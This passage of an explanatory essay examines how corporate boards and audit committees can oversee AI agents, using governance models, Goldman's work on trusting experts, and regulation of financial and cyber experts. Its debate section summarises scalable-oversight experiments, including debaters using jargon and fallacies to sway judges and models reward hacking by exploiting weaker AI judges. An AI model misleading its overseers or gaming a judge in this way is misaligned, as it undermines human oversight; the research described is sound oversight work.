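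In their review, Boivie and colleagues concluded that effective continuous monitoring by boards is unlikely in most large corporations. They based this judgement on many studies of separate barriers and did not measure how often boards fail. *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, draws a milder lesson from the review. It argues that improving boards' monitoring is worthwhile, but that companies should also rely on auditors, regulators, lenders and the press. For the accounts-payable agent, most of that work would fall to auditors, because a lender or a journalist would see even less of the agent than the committee does.

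The researchers think boards do better at giving advice and at concentrating for short periods, such as when they replace a chief executive or consider an acquisition. A board could give that kind of attention to a company's first important AI agent, but not to a steady stream of them. Watching an agent after its approval is also continuous work, which the researchers expect boards to do badly.

### What management chooses to tell the board

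Directors get much of their information from management, which may have reasons to withhold it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers can make the board's investigation easier by sharing what they know. They gain from this only if they expect the board's choice to leave them a share of their private benefit greater than *e*. When *e* is 0.9, that share must exceed 90%. Well-informed managers who disagree with the board even moderately often will therefore prefer to say little.

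*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a chief executive's choice of whether to share information with the board. In the model, the chief executive knows which projects are relevant, and the board can contribute its expertise only if it knows that too. A chief executive who shares the information gets better advice. But an informed board is also more likely to impose its own choice, and the chief executive values control.

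Let *I*, between 0 and 1, measure the board's independence. Let *g* be the distance between the project the chief executive wants and the one that would be best for shareholders, and *v* the uncertainty that remains after the board has given its advice. An uninformed board takes over the decision with probability *Ig*², and an informed board does so with probability *I*(*g*² + *v*). Informing the board therefore adds *Iv* to the chief executive's risk of losing control. This extra risk grows with the board's independence, but the value of the advice does not. If the chief executive values control highly enough, he or she will tell the board nothing once its independence exceeds a certain level.

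Career pressure could make finance executives value control more. FM Magazine reported in July 2026 that most senior finance leaders in a recent survey felt career pressure to show a return on their investment in AI agents. A chief financial officer under that pressure might hesitate to tell a demanding committee that the agent struggled with handwritten invoices, because the committee might postpone the project.

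Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a friendlier board that interferes less and is told more. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American lawmakers and stock exchanges did the opposite, giving independent directors a larger role. Another solution in the model is to separate advice from monitoring, as two-board companies in some European countries do. Ruth Aguilera, one of Boivie's co-authors, asks in Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?* whether some directors should only monitor. The chief financial officer could then discuss early doubts about the agent with a director who has no vote on it. That would encourage openness only if the adviser kept the doubts from the committee, which would then vote without knowing about them.

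Some evidence supports the theory. For *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, Adams (2009) surveyed directors and chief executives of Swedish listed companies, and 502 directors and 126 chief executives or their deputies responded. Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed. Among directors who worked in the company's own industry, those who saw their job mainly as monitoring felt less informed. Both results fit the theory, although chief executives may seek advice from directors who already know more. On average, directors rated the statement that they received sufficient information 4.8 out of 6. This seems to count against the theory, but directors cannot easily judge what management has left out.

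The survey also asked who usually makes the final decision on strategy. Directors put the board first, and chief executives put themselves first. Aghion and Tirole suggest other ways to find out, such as asking whom the decisions benefit, whom people in the organisation try to please, and how often superiors overrule their subordinates. The rate of overruling needs correcting for projects that managers never propose because they expect a refusal. For the accounts-payable agent, comparing the finance department's first plan with the version the committee approved would be more informative than the vote.

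### When each side knows something the other does not

The arguments so far depend on managers and directors wanting different things. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a person supervising an AI agent and shows that uninformed approval can do harm even when both want the same outcome. The model is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which one round's choice does not change the situation in the next.

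One of Tong's examples is a chief executive with no technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the software that logs users in. It has inspected the code and found a hidden fault that the rewrite would expose, causing logins to fail whenever many people used the system at once. The chief executive cannot see the fault, and the agent does not know whether the chief executive cares more about reliability or performance.

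Tong gives the numbers for an equivalent case with a warehouse robot. The proposal is worth +430 if it is sound and −840 if it is faulty, and the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so the supervisor lets it go ahead. The supervisor would want to step in only if the chance of a fault were above about 34%.

The agent could ask for a review, at a cost of 100. But if the supervisor treats such requests as routine, asking will not change the decision, so the agent has no reason to ask. The faulty proposal then goes ahead even though the agent has the information that would have stopped it. If both sides instead understand that the agent asks only when it has found a fault, the supervisor can infer the fault from the request and stop the proposal. Tong calculates an average gain of 96 per proposal, allowing for a 50% chance that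 the supervisor would want to go ahead regardless.

The accounts-payable agent refers large payments to a person based on the amount alone, so a referral doesn't indicate whether the invoice is suspicious. The reviewer would learn much more from a separate warning that the agent used only for signs of fraud, provided such warnings stayed rare.

Tong's result assumes that the agent recognises the fault and shares the supervisor's aims. An agent that mistakes a forged invoice for a real one will not report it. An audit committee is also further from the agent than Tong's supervisor is, because a warning would normally reach it through the finance department, whose managers have reasons to keep quiet, as Adams and Ferreira describe.

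### Whether AI tools close the directors' information gap

If management's authority comes from better information, directors could regain some authority by becoming better informed. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, a World Economic Forum article written with Marlen Heide, argues that AI is beginning to make this possible by giving directors analytical abilities that used to be concentrated in management. Directors may be able to spend less of their meetings receiving information and more challenging it. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, a paper in Stanford's Closer Look series, likewise predicts that easier searching will leave directors less often "in the dark". Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, whose survey of directors the article cites.

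Many directors already use such tools. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82% of 104 directors of US public companies had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months. Companies seem to know little about this use. In Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey mainly of corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, 71% of respondents did not know whether directors had used AI for work related to meetings. The survey also found that 47% of public companies did not expressly support directors' use of AI.

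Whether AI tools help directors evaluate a proposal depends on what the directors give them to read. About 30% of the directors in Corporate Board Member's survey had used AI to summarise board papers. A summary of the chief financial officer's twelve-page proposal can make it clearer or expose a contradiction, but it cannot supply a test result that the chief financial officer left out.

Outside evidence is more promising. *Using AI in the Boardroom* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) suggests that directors use AI to find independent data to challenge management with. A director might learn that criminals had deceived similar payment agents at other companies, and ask for a test with forged invoices. That would be an improvement, but the director would still need the company's own test to find out how its agent behaves. Management teams also already use AI to prepare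 board papers, according to the same article, so directors are not the only ones who benefit.

Ferreira and Li's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) models a board and a chief executive who both have AI. The chief executive faces problems of varying difficulty and can take the hardest ones to the board. Asking the board brings help, but it also suggests that the chief executive lacks ability, which raises the risk of dismissal. AI offers private advice without that risk. If a chief executive cannot solve 40 problems out of 100 and AI solves half of those, the board hears about only 20.

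In the model, shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board so that the chief executive will still bring it the remaining problems, which weakens monitoring. Directors' own use of AI partly offsets this effect, but reverses it only if AI improves their abilities considerably more than the chief executive's. The result is theoretical and depends on the board being good at solving the problems it receives. Directors who cannot evaluate AI agents have less help to offer, so management would have little reason to consult them about an agent even if it had no AI advice.

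Directors' knowledge of AI also comes largely from management. In Deloitte's survey, 77% of public companies had used management briefings or education sessions at meetings to improve the board's understanding of AI, and 26% had brought in outside experts. The people who want the accounts-payable agent approved might therefore be the ones who teach the audit committee how to judge it.

An AI tool would help the committee more if it could read the payment records and the supplier database directly. Management would have to grant that access, and someone outside the finance department would have to set up the tool and check its results. In Deloitte's survey, only 8% of public companies had guidance that directors should review or verify the output of AI tools. Without such checks, the committee would be relying on a second AI system that it could not evaluate.

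## The case that people who cannot evaluate a system can still approve it well

Defenders of lay directors can concede that the audit committee will never know the accounts-payable agent as well as the finance department does, because people often decide sensibly about things they cannot evaluate, such as which surgeon to use or which witness to believe. The committee might do the same by making managers reluctant to propose an unsafe agent, judging the people who vouch for the agent, or having someone argue against it.

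### Powerful and powerless rubber stamps

People call a committee that approves nearly everything a rubber stamp, whether it is powerless or powerful. A powerless committee approves whatever management wants because it has no real choice. When a committee is powerful, managers know it could refuse, so they bring only proposals it would accept.

Directors can do harm by misjudging their own power. If they wrongly think they have none, they may reject sound proposals just to prove their independence, and managers will learn that careful preparation doesn't help. Directors who overestimate their power may let the finance department do as it likes because they assume it would never dare to bring them a bad proposal.

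A simple inequality shows when the threat of refusal works. Suppose that management gains *G* from getting an unsafe agent past the committee and loses *L* if someone catches the fault, which happens with probability *q*. The threat deters management if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*,

or equivalently if *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, a detection chance above 10% is enough. If the loss only equals the gain, the chance must be above 50%.

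Directors can leave it to internal audit to find the faults. Suppose internal audit picks one proposal in five at random and retests the agent, and a retest reveals 60% of serious faults. An unsafe agent then has a 12% chance of being caught, which is just enough when *L* is 9*G*. The directors only have to insist on the retests and make sure that managers who hide faults are penalized.

This argument assumes that managers know when an agent is unsafe. A penalty cannot deter an honest mistake, although it may encourage managers to test the agent more thoroughly. It may also encourage them to avoid any test whose result they would have to disclose.

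The loss must also fall on the person who makes the proposal. A company may take a year to discover fraudulent payments, and the responsible manager may have left by then. If there is a 50% chance that the manager has left, the manager's expected loss falls from 9*G* to 4.5*G*, and the chance of detection must exceed 18% instead of 10%.

Finally, false alarms weaken the threat. Suppose the committee sometimes blames managers for faults that do not exist, so that a safe proposal brings them the same loss with probability *f*. If a safe proposal otherwise brings them no special gain, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*G*. When *L* is 9*G*, a 20% detection chance is more than enough without false alarms but too low if *f* is 15%.

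### What a 99% approval rate can conceal

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the government may conduct national-security surveillance, approves more than 99% of final applications. In the *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton 2013), the court's presiding judge explained why this figure is misleading. The government normally submits a draft at least a week in advance. A lawyer on the court's staff looks for weaknesses, calls the government with questions and writes an analysis for the judge. The government then learns which way the judge is leaning, and can revise the application, ask for a hearing or drop it.

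Between July and September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. The government also held back or withdrew some applications after learning that a judge would not approve them. Walton conceded that it could be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

A later spot check by DOJ OIG, the inspector general's office of the US Justice Department, was less flattering. Auditors reviewed 29 applications that the court had approved between the 2015 and 2019 fiscal years. They found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all 25 applications whose supporting files they could check, and the FBI could not find the other four files. After the auditors raised concerns, the department told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and said it considered four of the errors material. Lawfare,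 a publication on national-security law, pointed out that most of the errors were technical and that none had affected a decision.

The court could evidently change what the government asked for, but its review did not ensure that every stated fact had support. An audit committee might likewise persuade the finance department to lower the agent's payment cap without learning that the trial results were wrong.

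A near-100% approval rate therefore doesn't show which kind of rubber stamp a board is. To find out, the committee could keep the first draft of every proposal and a list of those that managers withdrew. If the finance department cut the agent's cap from $25,000 to $5,000 after a difficult meeting, the committee had some power. But managers may learn to ask for $50,000 so that they can settle for $25,000, so the company also needs independent checks of the agents that the committee approved. Internal audit could mix forged invoices with real ones. If approved agents often paid the forged invoices, the review would not be keeping unsafe agents out, even if it had changed many drafts.

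### Judging experts without sharing their expertise

Deterrence doesn't help when the finance department honestly believes an unsafe agent is safe. The committee then has to decide how far to trust the department's judgement. The law often lets directors rely on experts, but the experts can still be wrong.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree. John Hardwig, also a philosopher, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good. He distinguished esoteric statements, which only experts can check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check too. For example, only an expert can check whether the agent will cope with unfamiliar invoice formats, but the audit committee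 can check whether a supplier has received its money.

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

Novices can rarely judge an expert's arguments directly, but they can watch how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned against confusing this with speed and fluency, which may only reflect practice or coaching. A director may also need some expertise to tell a real answer from a confident change of subject. No one argues against the chief financial officer's case in the twelve-page paper, so the committee has no exchange to watch.

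Agreement among experts is more useful, but only if they could have disagreed. Suppose the committee is 80% confident that the agent is safe, and that a reviewer approves 90% of safe agents and 45% of unsafe ones. The reviewer's approval doubles the odds that the agent is safe from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises the committee's confidence to 89%. Approval from a second reviewer who is equally reliable and works independently doubles the odds again, which raises confidence to 94%.

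Goldman showed that a second opinion can also add nothing at all. It counts as further evidence only if

*P*(second approves | first approves, agent safe) > *P*(second approves | first approves, agent unsafe).

He called someone who fails this test a "non-discriminating reflector", because they are as likely to repeat the first expert's view when it is wrong as when it is right. If the second reviewer is one, the committee's confidence should stay at 89%, and a third or fourth reviewer of the same kind would not raise it.

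This is a serious problem when boards approve AI agents. The software supplier, the consultant who installs the agent, the company's AI risk team and an outside assurance firm might all endorse it after reading the same test results from the supplier. Goldman thought it "extremely common" for people in one field to be influenced by the same third party. The supplier and the consultant also both earn more if the project goes ahead. A lay director can at least ask each reviewer which tests they ran themselves. A reviewer who starts from the supplier's results but tries hard to find fault with them still adds some evidence, so complete independence isn't necessary.

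Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, in which established experts vouch for a colleague. A credential is therefore only as reliable as those experts' ability to recognise competence, and he cited a critique of the mental health professions that found plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. The chief financial officer's accounting qualification is weak evidence that they know how an AI agent will pay invoices, though it is good evidence that they know how invoices should be paid.

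Lay people can often understand an expert's interests better than the expert's arguments. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could be because companies chose to study their more promising drugs. The committee should still ask whose bonus depends on the agent and who pays the consultant. However, if everyone who understands the agent stands to gain from it, the committee will know to discount their advice but not what to believe instead.

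Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day will see whether it happens. The chief financial officer could likewise use the paper to predict how many payments per thousand will go to the wrong account in the first quarter, and how many suppliers will complain. After a few such papers, the committee would know whose forecasts to trust.

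Track records also have limits. The committee can score a forecast only if someone discovers the errors, and serious failures may be too rare to judge from a short record. If each customer's agent had a 10% chance of a serious failure, there would still be a 35% chance that a supplier's first ten customers had none. An update can also make an agent's past performance a poor guide to its future.

Goldman called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". He noted that jurors cannot look up a witness's record. An audit committee is better placed because it can postpone the vote and ask for more evidence. But Goldman's novice has two experts to compare, and the committee usually hears from only one.

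### Experiments with non-expert judges

AI researchers have studied what happens when a non-expert hears both sides of a question, because they want to know how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Its supporters hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

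In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an influential early test with models that are now obsolete. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which had the full text, argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software checked whether each quotation was genuine. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time. They scored 78% with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half, and 60% with no help.

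Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read a transcript, which is a problem for the view that directors mainly need to ask good questions. In a separate test, AI judges became less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues cautioned that the method depended on evidence the judge could trust. Without the confirmed quotations, a debater could have made up a different story.

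*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. Across 448 debate sessions, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across another 448 sessions with a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges ended up right in about 84% of the sessions with a correct adviser, but in only about 37% of those with a wrong one. When judges began with the right answer and a wrong adviser argued against it, they kept it only about half the time.

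These results suggest roughly how an opposing voice might help a committee. Suppose, as before, that 200 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe and management recommends them all. Suppose also that directors are as accurate as the judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, and that debate works equally well on safe and unsafe proposals.

| What the committee does | Safe proposals approved | Unsafe proposals approved | Chance that an approved proposal is unsafe |
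|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Hears management only | 671 | 125 | about 16% |
| Hears both sides | 561 | 60 | about 10% |

Hearing both sides halves the risk that an approved agent is unsafe, but the committee also turns down 239 safe agents. Compared with approving everything, hearing both sides is worthwhile only if approving an unsafe agent is at least 1.7 times as bad as refusing a safe one. An agent that might save $500,000 or lose $2 million easily meets that condition. The committee might do better to simply approve an agent that drafts meeting notes. The exact ratio means little, because judging a health claim differs from judging an AI agent, and a committee with doubts can order another test instead of refusing.

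A larger and more recent experiment also found a benefit, though the judges remained far from reliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements about little-known scientific developments. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it stayed roughly the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been a drift back towards that level.

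When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers into a vote that gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose to 65.3%. Discussion didn't help, since judges who talked the debate over scored 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterward. Most of the AI models that judged the debates showed no comparable gain, so directors should be wary of asking a chatbot to decide which side won.

In these experiments, the lone adviser was wrong half the time. Management is presumably right more often than that, and directors know what it recommends before they hear any objections. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to this one. They told 192 people that an AI system was right most of the time, and chose questions so that its initial answer was right for three in every four. Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before they questioned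 the system. This did not significantly improve their scores overall. Participants as a whole scored 71%, but would have scored 75% by always accepting the system's initial answer. However, those who had read arguments for both answers did better than the others on the questions the system had initially got wrong.

The table shows the same trade-off. A committee that usually gets good advice may make more mistakes overall if it listens to objections, but it may also catch more of the proposals that would have done serious damage.

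Good advocates can also mislead. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to bias how people judged the rest. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right, and only 30% of participants could identify that side. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

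The order of speaking made a bigger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. A committee that always reads management's paper first may give management a similar advantage. Participants who explained their verdicts in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better judges to begin with, so telling directors to concentrate on the evidence might not help as much.

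Debate may also become less effective as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 research that compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

### What an opposing paper would add

A board paper with one author leaves directors in much the same position as judges with a lone adviser, because nobody who knows the agent as well as the author has a reason to point out what the paper omits. A section on risks doesn't solve this, since the same author decides which risks to include and how serious to make them sound.

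The committee could commission a second paper that makes the best case for refusing the agent. Its author would need access to the agent, a budget for tests, and a boss other than the chief financial officer. Suppose the author copies 20 real invoices, changes the bank account on each, and finds that the agent pays seven of them. The chief financial officer replies that the author tested an old version, and that staff now telephone any supplier whose account has changed. The committee can ask the author to repeat the test with the current version and the telephone calls. The directors can then see whether the money would still have gone to the wrong account, even if they don't understand why the agent failed.

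Internal audit should confirm the results, as software confirmed the quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise the two papers may contradict each other on the facts, and the directors may side with the better writer. Internal audit would be a poor choice to write the opposing paper, because it would then have to check its own case.

The experiments also suggest that the two papers should be equally long, that half of the directors should read the opposing one first, and that each director should write down a verdict and a level of confidence before the discussion starts. The chair can then see whether anyone had doubts that they later kept to themselves.

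An author whose job is to object will always find something to object to, so the committee learns little from the existence of objections and more from which ones management cannot answer. The author may also exaggerate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a similar risk in training AI models. Models trained against an opposing critic were less able to exploit a weaker AI judge's mistakes, but without constraints the critic could learn to exploit the judge. The company could pay the author the same fee whatever the committee decides, and later compare the objections with what went wrong.

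A company that considers thirty agents a year could not afford a full opposing paper for each, but it could commission one for every agent that might cause a large loss and for a random selection of the others. If one smaller proposal in five faced an opposing paper, and the writers found 60% of serious faults, a manager whose smaller proposal had a serious fault would run a 12% risk of detection, the same as with random retests by internal audit.

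## The case for putting technical experts on the board

An opposing paper helps the audit committee only if its members can tell whether management has answered the objections. Suppose a director asks how the finance department knows that the accounts-payable agent will not pay forged invoices. The chief financial officer replies that the agent handled 99.7% of 5,000 test invoices correctly. This is true and relevant, but if only 15 of the test invoices were forged, an agent that paid all 15 and made no other mistakes would also score 99.7%.

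People who want technical experts on boards think every committee needs someone who would notice a gap in a technical answer during a meeting and ask, for example, how many of the invoices were forged. Lay directors can weigh an adviser's interests and track record, but that doesn't help them notice such gaps.

Research on cybersecurity supports the case for putting technical experts on the board. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* describes 38 interviews that Michelle Lowry, Anthony Vance and Marshall Vance of Virginia Tech held with directors, heads of security and consultants. Most of the experts they interviewed said that boards without cybersecurity expertise asked superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or reacted to incidents in the news. Some directors took their questions from published lists without fully understanding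 them. One consultant said that real understanding shows in the follow-up questions. Some boards relied on the head of security to teach them how to oversee security, which gave that person influence over how their own work was reviewed.

The three professors also asked 33 other heads of security what share of their peers filter what they tell the board to make themselves or their bosses look good. The median estimate was 40%, and only one person answered zero. Lay directors generally did not see this as a problem, and some were confident that they would notice it. The professors concluded that these directors were sincere but did not know enough to realise that their oversight wasn't working. Much of this evidence is the opinion of experts, who have reason to think expertise is valuable, and interviews alone cannot show whether boards with experts prevent more breaches.

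### The financial expert as a precedent

Financial reporting is the closest precedent. For more than twenty years, Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, has required American companies to disclose whether their audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if not, to explain why. It does not require them to appoint one.

Congress left the definition of a financial expert to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the rule the SEC (2003) adopted, an expert must understand accounting principles, financial statements, internal controls and the work of an audit committee. The expert must also be able to assess how a company applies accounting principles to estimates and reserves, and have experience with accounts about as complex as the company's. One person must have all these attributes, because the SEC rejected the idea that a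 committee could qualify collectively.

The SEC first proposed that only people with direct experience of preparing or auditing accounts could count as an audit committee's financial expert. Companies objected that such people were scarce, that the committee oversees accounting rather than doing it, and that it could hire experts when needed. The SEC then widened the definition to include people who had analysed accounts or actively supervised those who prepared them. Opponents of putting AI experts on boards now make much the same objections as those companies did.

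Companies responded quickly. Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005) reports that the share of S&P 500 boards naming a financial expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% in 2004. Some of these experts were new directors, but others had probably served for years without the title.

A similar definition for AI might require experience building or testing agents, or closely supervising people who did. It would be harder to apply, because AI agents have no counterpart to generally accepted accounting principles, which give accountants a common standard for checking a company's treatment of a reserve. Without such a standard, AI engineers may disagree about what a safe agent has to be able to do.

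### Whether financial experts improved reporting

*Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) examined share prices over the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees, all before the Act took effect. Prices rose by about 1.3% when the new member was an accounting expert, but did not react to the appointment of people with broader financial expertise. The gains were concentrated in companies that were relatively well governed. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* also found that prices rose when new members had financial expertise, based on 136 announcements, mostly by small companies.

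Such studies compare a company with itself a few days earlier, so they largely avoid crediting experts for the quality of the companies that appoint them. But they measure what investors expected, not what the experts went on to do. Investors may also have taken the appointment of an accountant as a sign that management had nothing to hide.

Other researchers studied misreporting directly. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) cites three studies that used data from before the Act, covering 44 companies that committed fraud, 87 that faced enforcement action and 159 that corrected their accounts. All three found that companies with financial experts on their audit committees were less likely to have such problems.

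Badolato and colleagues doubted that this would still hold once regulation had pushed companies to appoint experts. Using data from 2001 to 2008, they counted accounting irregularities that led to enforcement action or a settled shareholder lawsuit. They also measured the committee's status relative to management's, based on how many other boards people sat on and whether they had attended elite universities. Expertise reduced irregularities only if the committee also had high status. There were typically 28 irregularities per 1,000 company-years, and high status was associated with 5 to 13 fewer.

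Over the same years, audit committees gained financial experts but lost status relative to management. An AI engineer who joins a board of former chief executives might have the same problem. The engineer may point out that the 99.7% figure proves little, but the chief financial officer could dismiss the objection and the other directors could move on.

Reviews that pool many studies are more favourable to experts. *Audit committee financial expertise and earnings quality* (Bilal, Chen and Komal, 2018) combined 90 studies covering 165,529 company-years. Individual studies had produced mixed results, but together they showed that companies with financial experts on the audit committee had better-quality earnings figures. *Audit committee effectiveness, audit quality and earnings management*, which pooled 58 studies, found less earnings manipulation at companies whose audit committees had more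 expertise.

Pooling studies reduces the role of chance, but it cannot remove a bias that the studies share. The most likely bias is that better-run companies are more likely to appoint experts. Suppose that half of all companies are well run and have a 1% chance of an irregularity each year, while the others have a 5% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the well-run companies appoint an expert, compared with 30% of the others, and that the experts have no effect on irregularities. Companies with an expert would still have an annual irregularity rate of 2.1%, about half the 4.1% rate of companies without one.

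Badolato and colleagues checked one version of this problem, that high-status directors might avoid troubled companies or leave them early, and found no sign of it. A later study of Chinese companies by Bilal, Komal and colleagues (2023), *Do the educational profile, gender, and professional experience*, also tried to correct for such biases. It found that experts did more to limit earnings manipulation at private companies than at state-owned ones. Financial experts therefore probably help somewhat, but mainly where they have the standing to challenge management.

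### Cybersecurity experts and the SEC's 2023 decision

In 2022, the SEC proposed that companies disclose which of their directors, if any, had cybersecurity expertise. The proposal listed examples of relevant evidence, such as work experience and certificates, but did not define expertise. Supporters said that investors needed the information to vote on directors, and an SEC commissioner mentioned a letter of support from senators of both parties.

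Opponents replied that directors oversee many technical risks without being specialists in them. They expected the rule to make companies compete for a small number of candidates, and one argued that the cost might come out of the budget for defences. Some worried that hackers and foreign governments would target the directors companies named.

The SEC (2023) dropped the requirement to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise from its final rule. It accepted that managers do most of the designing and running of cybersecurity, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy often oversee them effectively. It also doubted that directors' expertise would be important to investors in every company. Companies still have to describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what relevant expertise their managers have. The interviews by Lowry and her colleagues cast doubt on whether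 generalist directors often oversee cybersecurity effectively, though the SEC was deciding what companies must disclose, not whom they should appoint.

*What's Next for Director Cyber Expertise?* (2023) cites a report by the accounting firm EY in which 61% of companies listed cybersecurity among the kinds of expertise they sought on the board.

It is harder to tell how many got it. Shapira and Nili (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, counted directors whom S&P 500 companies listed as having cyber expertise, and found 25 in 2016, 200 in 2019 and 723 in 2022. Of the 723, 570 had not been on the 2019 list. They were new to it for three reasons:

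| Why the director was new to the list | Directors |
|---|---|
| The company had added a cybersecurity row to its table of directors' skills | 348 |
| The director had joined the board since 2019 | 199 |
| The director had started ticking an existing cybersecurity box | 23 |

Only 275 of the 723 had official biographies that described them as cyber experts. At one company, three directors gained the expertise by taking a course. A member of a nomination committee, which selects candidates for the board, told Shapira and Nili that under outside pressure "everybody's checking every box". A rule that made companies disclose AI expertise could easily lead to the same box-checking.

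There is some statistical evidence that companies with IT experts on the board lose fewer records and less money when a breach occurs. Companies tend to add such experts after an attack, which could make the experts look less useful than they are, since they would be joining the companies with the worst problems.

### Training every director

European Union law gives duties to all members of a company's management body, whether or not any of them is an expert. NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. It requires management bodies to approve their organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members must also take training so that they can identify risks and assess the measures.

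DORA, an EU regulation that has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, has similar requirements for technology risk. The management body must approve the company's arrangements for managing that risk and is responsible for them. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training suited to the risks the company faces. In countries where companies have two boards, the management body may be the executives rather than the directors who supervise them.

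Neither law is specifically about AI agents, but DORA covers the risks of a bank's technology, including an agent that pays its suppliers. The management body would approve how the bank manages those risks, but not necessarily each agent.

*Why Boards Need Collective Cybersecurity Literacy*, from the American directors' association NACD, also argues that boards should build a shared understanding of cyber risk instead of relying on one expert. It warns against repeating the rush for financial experts that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

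If every director has some training, nobody has an excuse to leave the subject to a colleague. A good course could teach the whole committee to ask how many test invoices were forged, but it is less likely to prepare them for the fourth or fifth question. Neither EU law itself requires directors to pass a test, so a company could meet the training requirement with an annual presentation from the managers whose proposals the directors are asked to approve.

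### When other directors defer to the expert

A lone expert may make the rest of the board less careful. *Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, 2026), written by three partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, warns that other directors may stop challenging management on AI and lose the incentive to learn about it. Shapira and Nili heard the same concern about cyber experts from their interviewees. They also cite Enron, where several directors were financially sophisticated. A management professor suggested that this had encouraged the other directors to defer to them, which might help explain why the board missed an enormous fraud.

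The harm from deferring to an expert depends on what the other directors would have noticed. Suppose each of five lay directors has an independent 20% chance of spotting a fault in a proposal, which gives them a 67% chance together. If an expert with a 60% chance replaces one of them, the combined chance rises to 84% if the other four keep looking, but falls to 60% if they leave everything to the expert.

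Lay directors' judgments are not really independent, however, because they read the same paper and tend to miss the same things. Perhaps none of them would have asked how many invoices were forged. Adding an expert clearly helps with a fault like that, even if everyone else defers to the expert. Deference does more damage when a careful lay director could have found the fault, such as a payment cap that is obviously too high. The chair can reduce this damage by asking the expert to speak last.

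Advocates of technical experts can also reply that lay directors already defer to management, and would do better to defer to a colleague with no stake in the project. Shapira and Nili are not convinced, because directors tend to trust a fellow director more than an executive and may question the expert even less than they question executives.

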